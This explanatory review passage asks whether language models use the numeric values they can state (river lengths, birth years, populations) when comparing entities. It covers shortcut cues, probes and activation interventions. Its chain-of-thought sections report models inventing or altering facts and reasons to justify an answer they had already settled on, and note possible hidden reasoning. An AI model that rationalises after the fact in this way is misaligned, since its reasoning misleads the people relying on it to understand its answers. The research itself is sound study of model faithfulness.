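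Invented words are a stricter test because the model can't have seen them in familiar sentences. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) includes a question about what follows if "vuffs" are smaller than "feps". In Jiang and Zhai's tests, Qwen3.5-27B got 87.1% of questions right with invented comparative terms, about the same as with real ones. With invented words for directions, it got only 54.6% of the reworded questions right, even though the prompt explained how to reverse the directions.

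So current models can usually apply a comparison rule, especially if they reason first. When such a model wrongly ranks France above Brazil, it more likely lacks accurate values or doesn't use them. But reasoning doesn't always prevent errors. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a model that gave the same answer to two logically opposed questions about locations, with plausible reasoning each time.

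### What a failure shows

The usual objection to these tests is that a model may know the answer but misunderstand the question. Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, argue that a single prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. They raised accuracy on a set of facts from 31.1% to 39.6% by finding better prompts and combining the answers those prompts produced. Talmor and colleagues make the same point about their own tasks, for which they tried several wordings and kept the one that worked best on average across the models.

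Even a small change in punctuation can affect a model's accuracy. Lialin and colleagues found that adding a full stop changed accuracy by more than ten points in 6% of their combinations of model and task. In another test, BERT had to supply the last word of a sentence, and its accuracy was 3% without a full stop and 52.9% with one.

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) adds that reversing an ordinary sentence often changes its meaning, and that people's reasoning also depends on wording. For example, "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point when the illnesses are swapped. This is a good reason to expect a model to assign one order a higher probability. It does little to justify contradictory answers about size, because "Brazil is larger than France" and "France is smaller than Brazil" must both be true or both be false, even though their emphasis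 may differ.

The best evidence that wording was a problem is that training on the tasks raised BERT-large's accuracy in Lialin and colleagues' tests from 50.6% to 98.8% on ages and from 52.4% to 90.4% on object sizes. The training examples for the size task were about animals, so they couldn't have supplied the size of a laptop or a house. BERT probably had much of that information already and needed training to use it. GPT-2 XL's 52.6% is therefore poor evidence that it had stored no sizes, although it shows that the model couldn't use any sizes it had stored with this wording.

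The lower-bound argument is less convincing for comparisons than for facts such as birthplaces, because a comparison has only two possible answers. A shortcut or a lucky guess can make a model look better than it is. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) separates knowledge that a model shows under every wording from knowledge that it shows under only some, and counts both as within the model's knowledge. Success on at least one wording is far too easy a standard for comparisons, because a model that guessed independently on five wordings would get at least one right 97% of the time. It would get all five right only 3% of the time.

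A score near 50% on one template could mean that the model has no stored values, can't interpret the sentence or is biased towards one of the two words. RoBERTa's 12% on birth years is much harder to attribute to general confusion, because RoBERTa did fairly well on the same sentence with ordinary years and failed in a consistent direction when only the numbers changed.

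## Do models use the values they can state?

When a model wrongly answers that the Rhine is longer than the Danube, it may have stored the wrong lengths, or it may have stored accurate lengths and not used them. One way to find out is to ask for each length separately and check whether the model's choice agrees with its figures. Lehmann and colleagues did this with ten attributes and ten open models in a study published in March 2026, which is still the most direct test of this kind. The models often contradicted their own figures, and would have been right more often if they had followed them.

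### Ten attributes and twelve versions of each question

The researchers chose up to 1,000 entities from Wikidata for each attribute, starting with those with the most page views. They paired each entity with two others, one from each half of the range, so the 118 chemical elements made 236 pairs.

| Attribute | Entities | Higher value belongs to the more famous one | Higher value belongs to the one with the stronger word association |
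|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical elements, atomic number | 118 | 24% | 50% |
| Buildings, height | 1,000 | 50% | 55% |
| Cities, population | 1,000 | 63% | 61% |
| Countries, population | 196 | 68% | 68% |
| Mountains, elevation | 997 | 56% | 52% |
| Peppers, heat | 45 | 61% | 58% |
| People, followers | 999 | 58% | 52% |
| Rivers, length | 999 | 61% | 54% |
| Stadiums, capacity | 999 | 65% | 51% |
| Universities, students | 1,000 | 61% | 55% |

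The last two columns show how often a shortcut would lead to the entity with the higher value. Fame, measured by page views, is a modest guide for most attributes but misleading for elements, because familiar ones such as hydrogen and carbon are light. It is a surprisingly poor guide for followers, as people may read a lot about someone who has little presence on social media. George Michael, for instance, has about half as many followers in the data as the actor Mackenyu.

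Each model answered 12 versions of the question about each pair. Three templates asked which entity has the higher value and three asked which has the lower, and each template was used with the names in both orders. A model that always picks the first name therefore gets exactly half right. The models came from the Llama 3, OLMo-2, Qwen3 and Mistral families, had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and had to answer with only a name.

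The researchers asked each model for each entity's value in separate questions, using three wordings. They kept the answer with the lowest perplexity as the model's most confident estimate.

### Three measures

Lehmann and colleagues scored the answers in three ways:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of direct choices that are correct.
- Numerical accuracy is the share of comparisons that come out correctly when one ranks the two entities by the values the model stated.
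- Internal consistency is the share of direct choices that agree with the ranking by stated values.

Suppose a model gives roughly correct lengths for the Danube (2,850 kilometres) and the Rhine (1,230 kilometres). When asked "Which river is longer? Rhine or Danube?", it answers "Rhine", perhaps because that name came first. The comparison counts as a success for numerical accuracy and as a failure for the other two measures. The table covers all four possibilities.

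| Longer river by stated lengths | Longer river by direct choice | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Danube | Danube | All three measures |
| Danube | Rhine | Numerical accuracy only |
| Rhine | Danube | Pairwise accuracy only |
| Rhine | Rhine | Internal consistency only |

Every comparison belongs in one row, so the three scores are enough to work out the size of each row. If P is pairwise accuracy, N is numerical accuracy and C is internal consistency, the share of comparisons in which the stated values were right and the choice was wrong is

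(1 + N − P − C) / 2.

With made-up scores of 65% for P, 85% for N and 70% for C, this comes to 25%. The model contradicted its values in 30% of comparisons, so contradicting them gave the right answer in only 5%.

High consistency is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a model were right 90% of the time by each method, for unrelated reasons, its two answers would still match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for both right, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for both wrong).

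### Stated values did better than direct choices

Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy for every model, and the smallest models' pairwise choices were barely better than guessing. Pairwise accuracy rose with model size, but numerical accuracy didn't always rise with it. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had higher numerical accuracy than some much larger models. Better knowledge of the values therefore can't fully explain why larger models made better choices.

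Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) had already found a more extreme version of this gap in a controlled experiment, reported in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, gave the models practice questions about half of those people, and tested them on the other half. A model that could state everyone's birth month perfectly could not say whether the month was even-numbered unless it wrote the month down first. When the task was to compare two people on an attribute with 100 ranked options, such as whose university was better, accuracy was barely above chance after 2.5 million practice questions. The models had to learn those rankings, which may be harder than recognizing that 2,850 is more than 1,230. Still, the results leave little doubt that a model can store a fact and state it on request, yet be unable to use it in a comparison.

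For models trained on ordinary text, some of the gap may come from how Lehmann and colleagues collected the values. When a reply contained several numbers, their program kept the one closest to the truth, because a reply might also mention a year or give the same height in two units. But if a reply gave the length of a 256-kilometre river as 80 kilometres, or 250 with its tributaries, the program would record 250. This rule can only raise the measured numerical accuracy. The models had instructions to be brief, so such replies may have been rare, but Lehmann and colleagues don't report how many there were.

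The test was also uneven because each stated value was the most confident of three answers, while pairwise accuracy was averaged over all 12 versions of the question. In addition, the order of names can't cause errors in a question about one river. It would have been fairer to combine a model's 12 choices about a pair into one answer before comparing it with the stated values, since this would cancel out much of the effect of order. The gap might then be much smaller.

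Llama3-8B's strong numerical accuracy may also be overstated. The model gave no usable number 11.4% of the time on average, and 47.6% of the time for one attribute. The researchers excluded these cases from all three measures. If most of the failures were on obscure entities, the remaining values would be the model's more accurate ones. The exclusions can't explain Mistral-7B's result, because that model gave a usable number more than 99% of the time.

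A model could answer both kinds of question about cities correctly and still count as inconsistent, because the numerical questions ask for the population including the metropolitan area, while the direct ones ask only which city has the larger population. For example, Madrid has more people than Paris within its city limits, but the Paris metropolitan area has far more people than Madrid's.

These problems probably exaggerate how often the models ignored their values. They are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because swapping the two names changed many answers, and a swap should not affect a comparison of lengths.

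### Separating the shortcuts from the values

A shortcut and a stored value often lead to the same answer, as they do for Mount Everest. To separate them, Lehmann and colleagues built a balanced test set. They labelled each question by whether each of four things pointed to the right answer:

- fame, meaning that the entity with the higher value was also the more famous one
- order, meaning that this entity came first
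- co-occurrence, meaning that its name had the stronger association with words such as "longest"
- stated values, meaning that the model's own figures ranked the pair correctly.

Four yes-or-no labels make 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or cells. For each template, the researchers drew as many questions from every cell as the smallest cell contained. In the resulting set, each of the four is right half the time, regardless of whether the other three are right, so a model that relied only on fame would score 50%.

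They then calculated a risk ratio, a measure borrowed from epidemiology, for each cue. The ratio is the model's accuracy when the cue points to the right answer divided by its accuracy when the cue points to the wrong one. Suppose a model answers 1,600 balanced questions about which entity is larger. It gets 560 of 800 right when the larger entity comes first (70%) and 280 of 800 right when it comes second (35%). The risk ratio for order is 70/35 = 2. The model's overall accuracy is 52.5%, so someone who looked only at that figure would think it was guessing.

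To get a feeling for the size of these ratios, imagine a model that follows a cue on a share q of the questions and is right half the time on the rest. Its risk ratio is

(1 + q) / (1 − q).

Assuming 50% accuracy on the rest is reasonable here, because following any of the other three would give 50% accuracy in a balanced set. The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Cue | Risk ratio | Equivalent share of questions |
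|---|---|---|
| Order, Qwen3-1.7B | Nearly 2 | About 33% |
| Fame | 1.1 to 1.25 | 5% to 11% |
| Co-occurrence | 1.05 to 1.15 | 2% to 7% |
| Stated values, largest models | About 1.5 | 20% |

Order was the strongest shortcut in every model, and in most small and middle-sized models it mattered more than the stated values. The larger the model, the more the stated values mattered. Fame and co-occurrence had small effects at every size.

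On ordinary pairs, the largest models probably use their stated values much more often than the 20% found here, because balancing makes the questions unusual. The model's figures rank the pair wrongly in half of these questions, and such pairs are likely to involve obscure entities or nearly equal values. The model may have better information about these pairs than the figures it states. For similar reasons, Lehmann and colleagues warn against comparing the ratios of different models. An improvement of ten percentage points gives a ratio of 1.2 from a starting point of 50%, but only 1.125 from 80%.

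The balancing didn't always work. A set with equal numbers in 16 cells must contain a multiple of 16 questions. For 15 of the 100 combinations of model and attribute, the set has 90 questions or fewer, and none of those 15 totals is a multiple of 16. Some cells were probably empty. Nearly all of these sets concern countries, peppers or elements. The sets for rivers, cities and most other attributes contain thousands of questions, and their totals are multiples of 16.

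### How well the study measured fame and co-occurrence

Lehmann and colleagues did not count how often a river's name appears near "longest". They used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. For each attribute they chose five words for high values and five for low ones, and averaged the embeddings of each group. The score for an entity e is

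cos(e, v⁺ − v⁻),

where v⁺ and v⁻ are the two averages and cos measures how far two lists point in the same direction. A high score means that the name is more like "longest" and "broadest" than like "shortest" and "narrow".

The ConceptNet Numberbatch embeddings give only a rough measure of co-occurrence, because they draw partly on ConceptNet's collection of facts and weren't built from the text that these ten models learned from. An inaccurate measure of a cue usually makes the cue's effect look smaller. The low ratios for co-occurrence therefore show that this measure matters little, but word association itself could matter more.

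Page views are also a weak measure of fame for little-known entities. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared page views with how often entities appear in the training text of OLMo models, and found an average correlation of only 0.10 for little-known entities. Lehmann and colleagues reduced this problem by starting with the most-viewed entities, but a list of 999 rivers must still include some little-known ones.

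Lehmann and colleagues may also have left some cues unmeasured. Chan and colleagues, who studied when such shortcuts arise in training, also tested whether models judge a country's area by its population or GDP. The balanced set doesn't control for shortcuts like that. Lehmann and colleagues estimated how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both the cue and the model's accuracy to explain away each effect. For fame and co-occurrence, fairly weak links would be enough, with risk ratios of about 1.1 to 1.6. The effect of order is far more secure, because the researchers set the order themselves and asked every question both ways.

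### Predicting choices without any values

The researchers next asked how well one could predict a model's choices from shortcuts alone. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

P(model picks the first name) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bF + cW)).

F is 1 if the first entity is the more famous one and 0 if not, and W is 1 if word association favours the first entity and 0 if not. The regression estimates a, b and c from the model's choices, and a large a means the model tends to pick the first name whatever it is. For example, with a = 0.2, b = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the predicted chance that the model picks the first name is 75% when both cues favour it and still 55% when neither does. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each model, template and attribute, and tested it on questions they had not used for fitting.

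Across the ten attributes, the regression correctly predicted from 59% (Llama3-1B) to 70% (OLMo2-7B) of a model's choices. It predicted the smallest models' choices better than their stated values did, but for the larger models the stated values were better predictors, though not by much.

The figures for larger models are weaker evidence of a shortcut than they seem, because a shortcut can predict the choices of a model that never uses it. The less famous element has the higher atomic number in 76% of pairs, so fame would predict about 76% of the choices of a model that always answered correctly. The regression's accuracy on elements was 74% for Mistral-24B and 75% for both OLMo2-32B and Qwen3-32B, about what one would expect if these models used the correct atomic numbers.

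The more informative questions are those where the stated values and the regression predict different choices. Lehmann and colleagues sorted every answer into four groups.

| Group | Do stated values predict the choice? | Does the regression predict it? | How the researchers read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | Yes | No | The model compared values |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Either explanation is possible |
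| Shortcuts only | No | Yes | The model used surface cues |
| Neither | No | No | Noise, or an unknown cue |

Small models such as Llama3-1B and OLMo2-1B had more answers in the "shortcuts only" group than in "values only", and the larger models had the reverse. A model that tossed a coin would have equal numbers in those two groups, and also equal numbers in "both" and "neither". In fact "neither" was rare in most models, so few of their choices were random. (Fitting the regression to the model's own choices makes that group somewhat smaller than it would otherwise be.)

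Answers in the "values only" group were mostly right, and those in the "shortcuts only" group were mostly wrong. This is not very surprising, because the stated values were usually correct and, with only two possible answers, a choice that contradicts correct values has to be wrong.

The researchers swapped the two names in the "both" group's questions and asked again. In small and middle-sized models, many answers changed with the order, as the regression predicted, so their earlier agreement with the stated values had been partly luck. OLMo2-7B's answers changed especially often. In the larger models, about 30% of the answers stayed the same although the regression now predicted the opposite, which suggests that these answers rested on values. About half stayed in the "both" group, so the swap did not show whether they rested on values.

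### Do larger models choose when to use their values?

Lehmann and colleagues also looked at what distinguishes the pairs on which a model follows its values ("values only") from those on which it follows shortcuts ("shortcuts only"). They compared the two groups using Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. For the gap between a pair's two stated values, d was about 0.04 in the 1-billion-parameter models and 0.79 in the 32-billion-parameter ones. If the gaps are normally distributed, a random "values only" pair has a wider gap than a random "shortcuts only" pair about 51% of the time in the small models and 71% in the large ones.

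Large models also tended to use shortcuts when their numerical values were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the question. The researchers conclude that larger models choose more sensibly between the two strategies, using their values when those are reliable, which they call a kind of "meta-cognitive capability". This would explain how a 32-billion-parameter model can choose better than Mistral-7B without knowing the values better.

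A simpler explanation fits the same results. Suppose a model gives each river points and picks the one with the higher total. The river named first gets one point, and the longer river gets twice the natural logarithm of the ratio between the lengths. The Danube is 2.3 times as long as the Rhine, so it gets about 1.7 points for length and the model picks it in either order. A river of 110 kilometres gets only 0.2 points for length against one of 100, so the model picks whichever comes first. Its answers about wide gaps would be classified as "values only" and its answers about narrow ones as "shortcuts only", although it uses the same rule for both. The rule would also fit a larger model's results if that model gave length more weight.

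Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their analysis doesn't identify causes. They studied only what the models wrote, and telling the two explanations apart would require examining or altering the models' internal activity. Under either explanation, values matter more in larger models, and most where they are least likely to mislead.

### Rewording, and asking for the smaller one

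The figures small models gave depended on how the question was worded. If three wordings produce 500, 1,000 and 1,500, the spread (the standard deviation) is about 40% of the average. Spreads generally narrowed as models got larger. When a model gives three different lengths for a river, it isn't obvious which one to treat as the "stated value" that its choice should agree with.

Models usually made the same choice across the three wordings of each direct question, and larger models again did so more reliably. But this was an easy test. For buildings, the three questions about which is taller differ only in whether the instruction begins with "Only state", "Respond with only" or "Provide only". The changes of name and wording that caused problems for earlier models were much larger.

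Asking for the smaller entity had a clearer effect. Most models were less accurate when asked which city has the smaller population than when asked which has the larger. The difference was smaller for larger models and negligible for Qwen3-32B.

One possible cause is a habit of picking the more famous name whatever the question. For countries, that habit would give the right answer 68% of the time on "larger" and 32% of the time on "smaller". The risk ratio for fame seems likely to average over both kinds of question. If so, it would largely miss this habit, because the gain on one kind cancels the loss on the other. It would mainly detect a more specific rule, that the more famous name is the larger one. The models' total reliance on fame may therefore be greater than the risk ratio of 1.1 to 1.25 suggests.

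### Reasoning before answering

In all these tests, the models had to answer immediately. Lehmann and colleagues also let the three Qwen3 models reason in writing for up to 1,024 tokens before choosing. Pairwise accuracy rose by five to nine percentage points, and internal consistency rose nearly as much. In the two larger models, the effects of order, fame and co-occurrence became negligible. In Qwen3-1.7B, the effect of order shrank but was still decisive.

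Even when the models could write down both lengths and compare them, they contradicted their own figures more often than one might expect. The researchers read a sample of the reasoning and found several causes. Some models skipped the reasoning, and some relied on general impressions. Qwen3-32B, for example, suggested that the Krka is longer than the Breg partly because the Krka has famous waterfalls and longer rivers can have more features. In many cases a model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

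Sometimes the reasoning contained different numbers from the ones the model had given earlier. Asked separately, Qwen3-8B put the Dragon's Breath pepper at 1 million Scoville units and the Trinidad Scorpion Butch T at 1.4 million. In its reasoning it gave 2.5 million and 1.4 million, which are close to the true figures, and correctly concluded that the Butch T is milder. This counts as an inconsistency, even though the model had recalled a better value the second time rather than ignored its knowledge. The same is true of the other two examples that the researchers print in full, and in all three the separately stated values rank the pair wrongly while the final answer is right. Internal consistency therefore does not distinguish between failing to use a value and using a different value from the one stated earlier.

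We can't tell from the written reasoning which of these happened, because a model may write numbers that played no part in its decision. To check for this, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning off partway and made the model answer from what it had written so far. If that answer already matches the final one, the rest of the reasoning probably didn't produce it. For comparisons, a natural place to cut would be just before the second number. A model that compares the two lengths shouldn't be able to answer reliably at that point, though it might if the first river is very long. Lehmann and colleagues did not try this.

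The best evidence about larger models comes from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, which tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 4,834 pairs of opposed questions. In one pair, the first question is whether Lota, Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and the second is whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. The models answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step. The researchers flagged a pair when accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type.

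The researchers flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance. The rates for the better models are low, especially since the researchers left out well-known entities to make the questions harder. Claude's rate rose to 0.25% with a much longer allowance. The researchers found that Claude had often declined to answer with the short allowance, and that with the longer one it sometimes made up reasons for an answer.

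In the flagged pairs, models often changed the facts to suit the answer, such as by giving the same film two different release dates. In the typical model, 52% of flagged pairs involved changed facts alone, and another 18% involved the same facts with a different argument. The researchers acknowledge that rewording a question may simply lead the model to produce a different date. They think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, partly because they could predict one model's leaning towards "yes" or "no" from its internal activity before the reasoning began. They didn't ask the models for the dates separately, so the study can't show whether the models contradicted values they would otherwise have stated.

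### What is known about current models

The largest models that Lehmann and colleagues tested have 32 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test, with separately stated values and a balanced set, on current frontier models, so the evidence about them is indirect.

The effect of order does seem to be weaker in larger models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer among the four positions of multiple-choice questions. When models answered directly and without examples, accuracy varied by 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 7.8 for Qwen3-32B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. But it varied by 8.1 points for DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Asking DeepSeek-V4 to think step by step reduced this to 1.5. Results from four-option exam questions may not carry over exactly to a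 choice between two rivers.

It is less clear whether large models can combine two remembered facts without writing them down. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, using only facts that each model could state on its own. With reasoning turned off, three large models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, answered between 37% and 64% of the two-fact questions correctly. When the prompt contained the facts, they answered every question correctly. This looks like the gap between stating and using values, in far larger models, but the tasks differ. A model must identify the director before it can look up the birth year, while it can recall the lengths of two rivers independently.

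Adding two remembered numbers is closer to comparing them. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models for sums such as the atomic number of an element plus the age at which a certain person died, without letting them write out their reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 91.5% correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 85.1% correctly. Worked examples and repeated questions or filler text gave the models some help. Greenblatt also warns that Gemini may occasionally have used hidden reasoning.

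Fame and order don't help a model find a sum, and a guess is almost never right, so these models must usually have recalled both numbers and combined them. A comparison is easier because rough values are often enough. The results are therefore good evidence that frontier models can compare stored values without writing them down. They don't show that the models do so when someone asks which of two rivers is longer, because a shortcut will often give the right answer to that question.

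## Are the values inside the model, and do they drive the answer?

Researchers have found birth years and similar values inside several open models, and altering these values changes the year in a model's answer. There is weaker evidence that models also use them to compare two people.

### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes the list to the next layer. In Llama-2-7B, each list has 4,096 numbers. The model's weights stay the same after training, but it computes new activations for every text. After it processes "Karl Popper", the activations at "Popper" may carry information about when the philosopher was born.

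A probe is a simple formula that tries to recover such a fact from the activations. The most common kind is linear:

estimate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b,

where a₁ to a_d are the activations. Researchers choose the numbers w and b to fit people whose birth years they know, then try the formula on other people. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a probe that does no better than always giving the average year. The w's also define a direction, a particular mix of activations that increases as the estimated year gets later.

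A good probe score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) points out that anything that can be extracted from the text is probably also in the activations in some form, so a probe mainly tests how easily the information can be extracted. The probe is also trained separately from the model, so it may pick up a pattern that the model's later layers ignore.

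Researchers can test whether the model uses a value to produce its answer with an intervention: they change the activations partway through the computation, let the model finish, and look at the new answer. If moving the activations along the birth-year direction changes the answer as predicted, the later layers must depend on something in that direction.

### A birth year that a probe finds but the model ignores

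Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a clear example of the difference. They had Llama-2-7B complete "[name] was born in 19" for 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They looked for a birth-year direction in three ways, and tested each direction by copying one person's position along it to another person. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade for the second person should change to the first person's.

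| How they found the direction | Error in reading the year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Training it to change the answer | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Both columns give average squared errors, but only the last is in squared decades. Without any intervention, the error in that column is also 13.7, which means the answer is typically off by about 3.7 decades. Intervening on the direction that was best for reading the year therefore had no effect on the answer, and intervening on the worst one had the largest effect.

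Some of the ordinary probe's success was overfitting, since its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on people outside its training data. But overfitting isn't the whole explanation, because in a much smaller model, moving activations along an ordinary probe's direction did almost nothing even though the probe was very accurate on unseen cases.

The cause lies in how regression sets its weights. If one describes the activations by patterns that are uncorrelated with each other, the weight on each pattern is

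w = covariance with birth year / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of people and λ is a penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. With 8,000 people and birth years scaled to a variance of 1, an irrelevant pattern with a standard deviation of 1 will typically have an accidental covariance of about 0.011, and a weight of the same size. One with a standard deviation of 0.01 will have a covariance of about 0.00011 but a variance of only 0.0001, so its weight is about 1.1, a hundred times as large. Ridge regression with the penalty used here, 10,000, cuts that weight to about 0.0001.

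Even the best directions only halved the error, so the model probably also takes birth years from elsewhere in its activations.

### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui used partial least squares, which finds a few directions along which the activations covary strongly with the value of interest. This makes it less likely than ordinary regression to choose an irrelevant direction along which the activations barely vary.

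Researchers asked Llama 2 13B about 1,000 well-known entities for each of six properties, and fitted the directions to the model's own answers, right or wrong. Seven directions were enough to predict the birth years it gave with an R² of 0.91. For the other properties, R² was at least 0.79, except for elevation, where it was 0.43. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the entities, the method found no predictive directions.

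They then pushed the activations along one direction at a time and asked for the value again. Llama correctly says that Karl Popper was born in 1902. As the push along one birth-year direction went from strongly negative to strongly positive, Llama's answer rose through 1880, 1882, 1902, 1929, 1968 and 2012. Other directions worked less well. Pushing one way along the direction most closely linked to birth year raised the answer to 1941, but pushing the other way lowered it to 1619 and then raised it to 1888.

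Across 100 entities not used for fitting, the size of the push and the stated birth year had an average rank correlation of 0.84. For population the correlation was only 0.65, and the answers could be absurd. A push along the population direction changed the model's answer for the German town of Zittau from 40,000 people to 7.5 billion. Elevation had the worst fit of the six properties but one of the strongest effects, with a correlation of 0.88, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how strongly its direction affects the answer.

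Pushing along the direction for one property also changed others. For example, pushing along the birth-year direction changed the death years the model stated, with a correlation of 0.68. This is partly expected, because people born later usually die later. But on average, pushes had a correlation of 0.58 with properties they weren't meant to change, compared with 0.85 for the intended property.

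Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* that a probe trained on when people's careers began estimated their birth years better than a probe trained on birth years. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe for the area of places also captured a good deal of information about their population, even after the researchers controlled for the link between the two. So if someone shifted the model's representation of France along an "area" direction and the model then ranked France above Brazil, the shift might have worked by changing something closer to population.

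These experiments show that models use such directions when they state a value. Heinzerling and Inui left open whether a model's comparisons also depend on these directions.

### From stating a year to comparing two

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, took up that question with birth years, death years and latitudes. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, as follows:

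1. They asked the model for each entity's value and dropped the entities it got wrong.
2. They paired the rest to make 5,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Lionel Messi, and then dropped the pairs the model compared wrongly.
3. They fed in the remaining questions and used partial least squares to predict each entity's value from the activations at the end of its name.
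4. They pushed the activations at the end of the second name along the main direction and counted how many answers changed.

The push changes the activations h to

h + α v/‖v‖,

where v is the direction, ‖v‖ is its length and α sets the size of the push. For comparison, the researchers also pushed in a random direction.

| Property | Values stated correctly, best prompt | Comparisons correct, range over ten prompts | Effect of the push |
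|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 72.3% | 50.0% to 75.6% | Far more changes than a random push |
| Death year | 67.0% | 50.1% to 74.8% | Far more changes than a random push |
| Latitude | 72.0% | 37.8% to 56.0% | Only slightly more |

R² was above 0.8 for all three properties, including latitude, where the push had little effect. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results on birth years, the only property the researchers tested them on.

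The model had already given the right value for every entity in these questions, but with one wording it still did no better than chance at comparing birth years. Lehmann and colleagues found the same gap between stated values and direct choices. Most of the wordings differ only slightly. If the prompts are listed in the same order as their scores, "Was X born prior to Y?" got 75.6% and "Was X born first compared to Y?" got 50.0%.

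The push worked only in roughly the first half of the layers. This fits an account in which the model recalls both values early and compares them later, since changing the activations at a name should do nothing once the model has passed the information on. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) shows that a model of this type can work that way. The researchers trained a small model on invented entities, each with values for 20 attributes. They swapped activations between questions and found that roughly the lower five of its eight layers retrieved the two values and the upper layers compared them. But a model that relied on fame would also have to pass information on from the names, so the timing in Llama doesn't show what that information was.

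### What a changed answer shows

El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that models extract the two values and then use them to answer. Their results show that something in the direction they found affects the answer, but their measure can't show that it is the birth year. The measure counts every change in the answer, whether or not pushing the model along that direction should have caused that change.

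Suppose half of the answers to "Was X born before Y?" are initially "yes". A strong push meant to make Y's birth year later should then make every answer "yes". The table compares this with two other effects the push might have.

| What the push does | "No" becomes "yes" | "Yes" becomes "no" | All answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the second birth year later | Always | Never | 50% |
| Makes the model agree with any question | Always | Never | 50% |
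| Makes the model answer at random | Half the time | Half the time | 50% |

Counting the two kinds of change separately would reveal random answers. To rule out a general tendency to agree, one could ask whether X was born *after* Y, because a later year for Y should then produce "no". All ten of the study's birth-year prompts ask whether the first person is older, so none provides this check. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) proposes a similar check for interventions in general, which keeps the intervention the same and changes only how the answers are written.

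The random push is also a weak comparison. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any given direction by only 1/64, so a random push barely affects any one feature. Comparing against a push along the latitude direction, or along a direction fitted to shuffled birth years, would better test whether birth year matters.

Dropping the wrongly compared pairs causes a different problem, because the pairs that remain can include lucky guesses. If the model compares the values for some pairs and guesses on the rest, an accuracy of 75.6% would mean that it guesses on about half the pairs and that about a third of its correct answers are lucky. For latitude, with an accuracy of 56%, nearly four fifths would be lucky. This may be why the latitude push did so little, since there is no comparison to disturb when the model is guessing.

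The dropped pairs could also have helped answer the question Heinzerling and Inui left open. If the model had placed two people in the wrong order along the birth-year direction, its wrong answer would be evidence that it used the direction, but if the order was right, the error would suggest that the model didn't use it.

El-Shangiti and colleagues acknowledge that they also didn't explore how the results depend on the size of the push. A very large push could produce activations that never occur naturally and disrupt the model in unrelated ways. Varying the size would also be a good test of the theory. Ronaldo and Messi were born two years apart, and Einstein and Newton more than 230. A push that moves the second person's birth year by 50 years should be able to reverse the comparison of Ronaldo and Messi but not that of Einstein and Newton. If both reverse equally easily, the push isn't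 acting like a change of year.

The study therefore makes it likely that the comparisons depend on information about the entities that is related to their birth years. It is weaker evidence that the model recalls two years and checks which is earlier.

### When the numbers are in the question

Comparing written numbers is simpler, because the model doesn't have to recall anything about an entity. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to pick the larger of two numbers, one of them in scientific notation (for example, 5.7 × 10² and 580). Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got 50% to 70% of these comparisons right, and GPT-4.1 got 94%. The smaller models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

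Probes did much better. For Mistral-7B, a linear probe recovered the size of a number with a typical error of 2.3% in the artificial questions and 19.06% in scientific papers. Another probe, applied at the end of the question, identified the larger number more than 90% of the time in every model tested.

If the activations contain both sizes, a linear probe can make the comparison itself by subtracting one from the other, so the second probe alone doesn't show that the models had already worked out the answer. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence that the models did more than store the sizes. When the numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing the two recovered sizes was no better than guessing, but the second probe remained much more accurate in four of the seven models.

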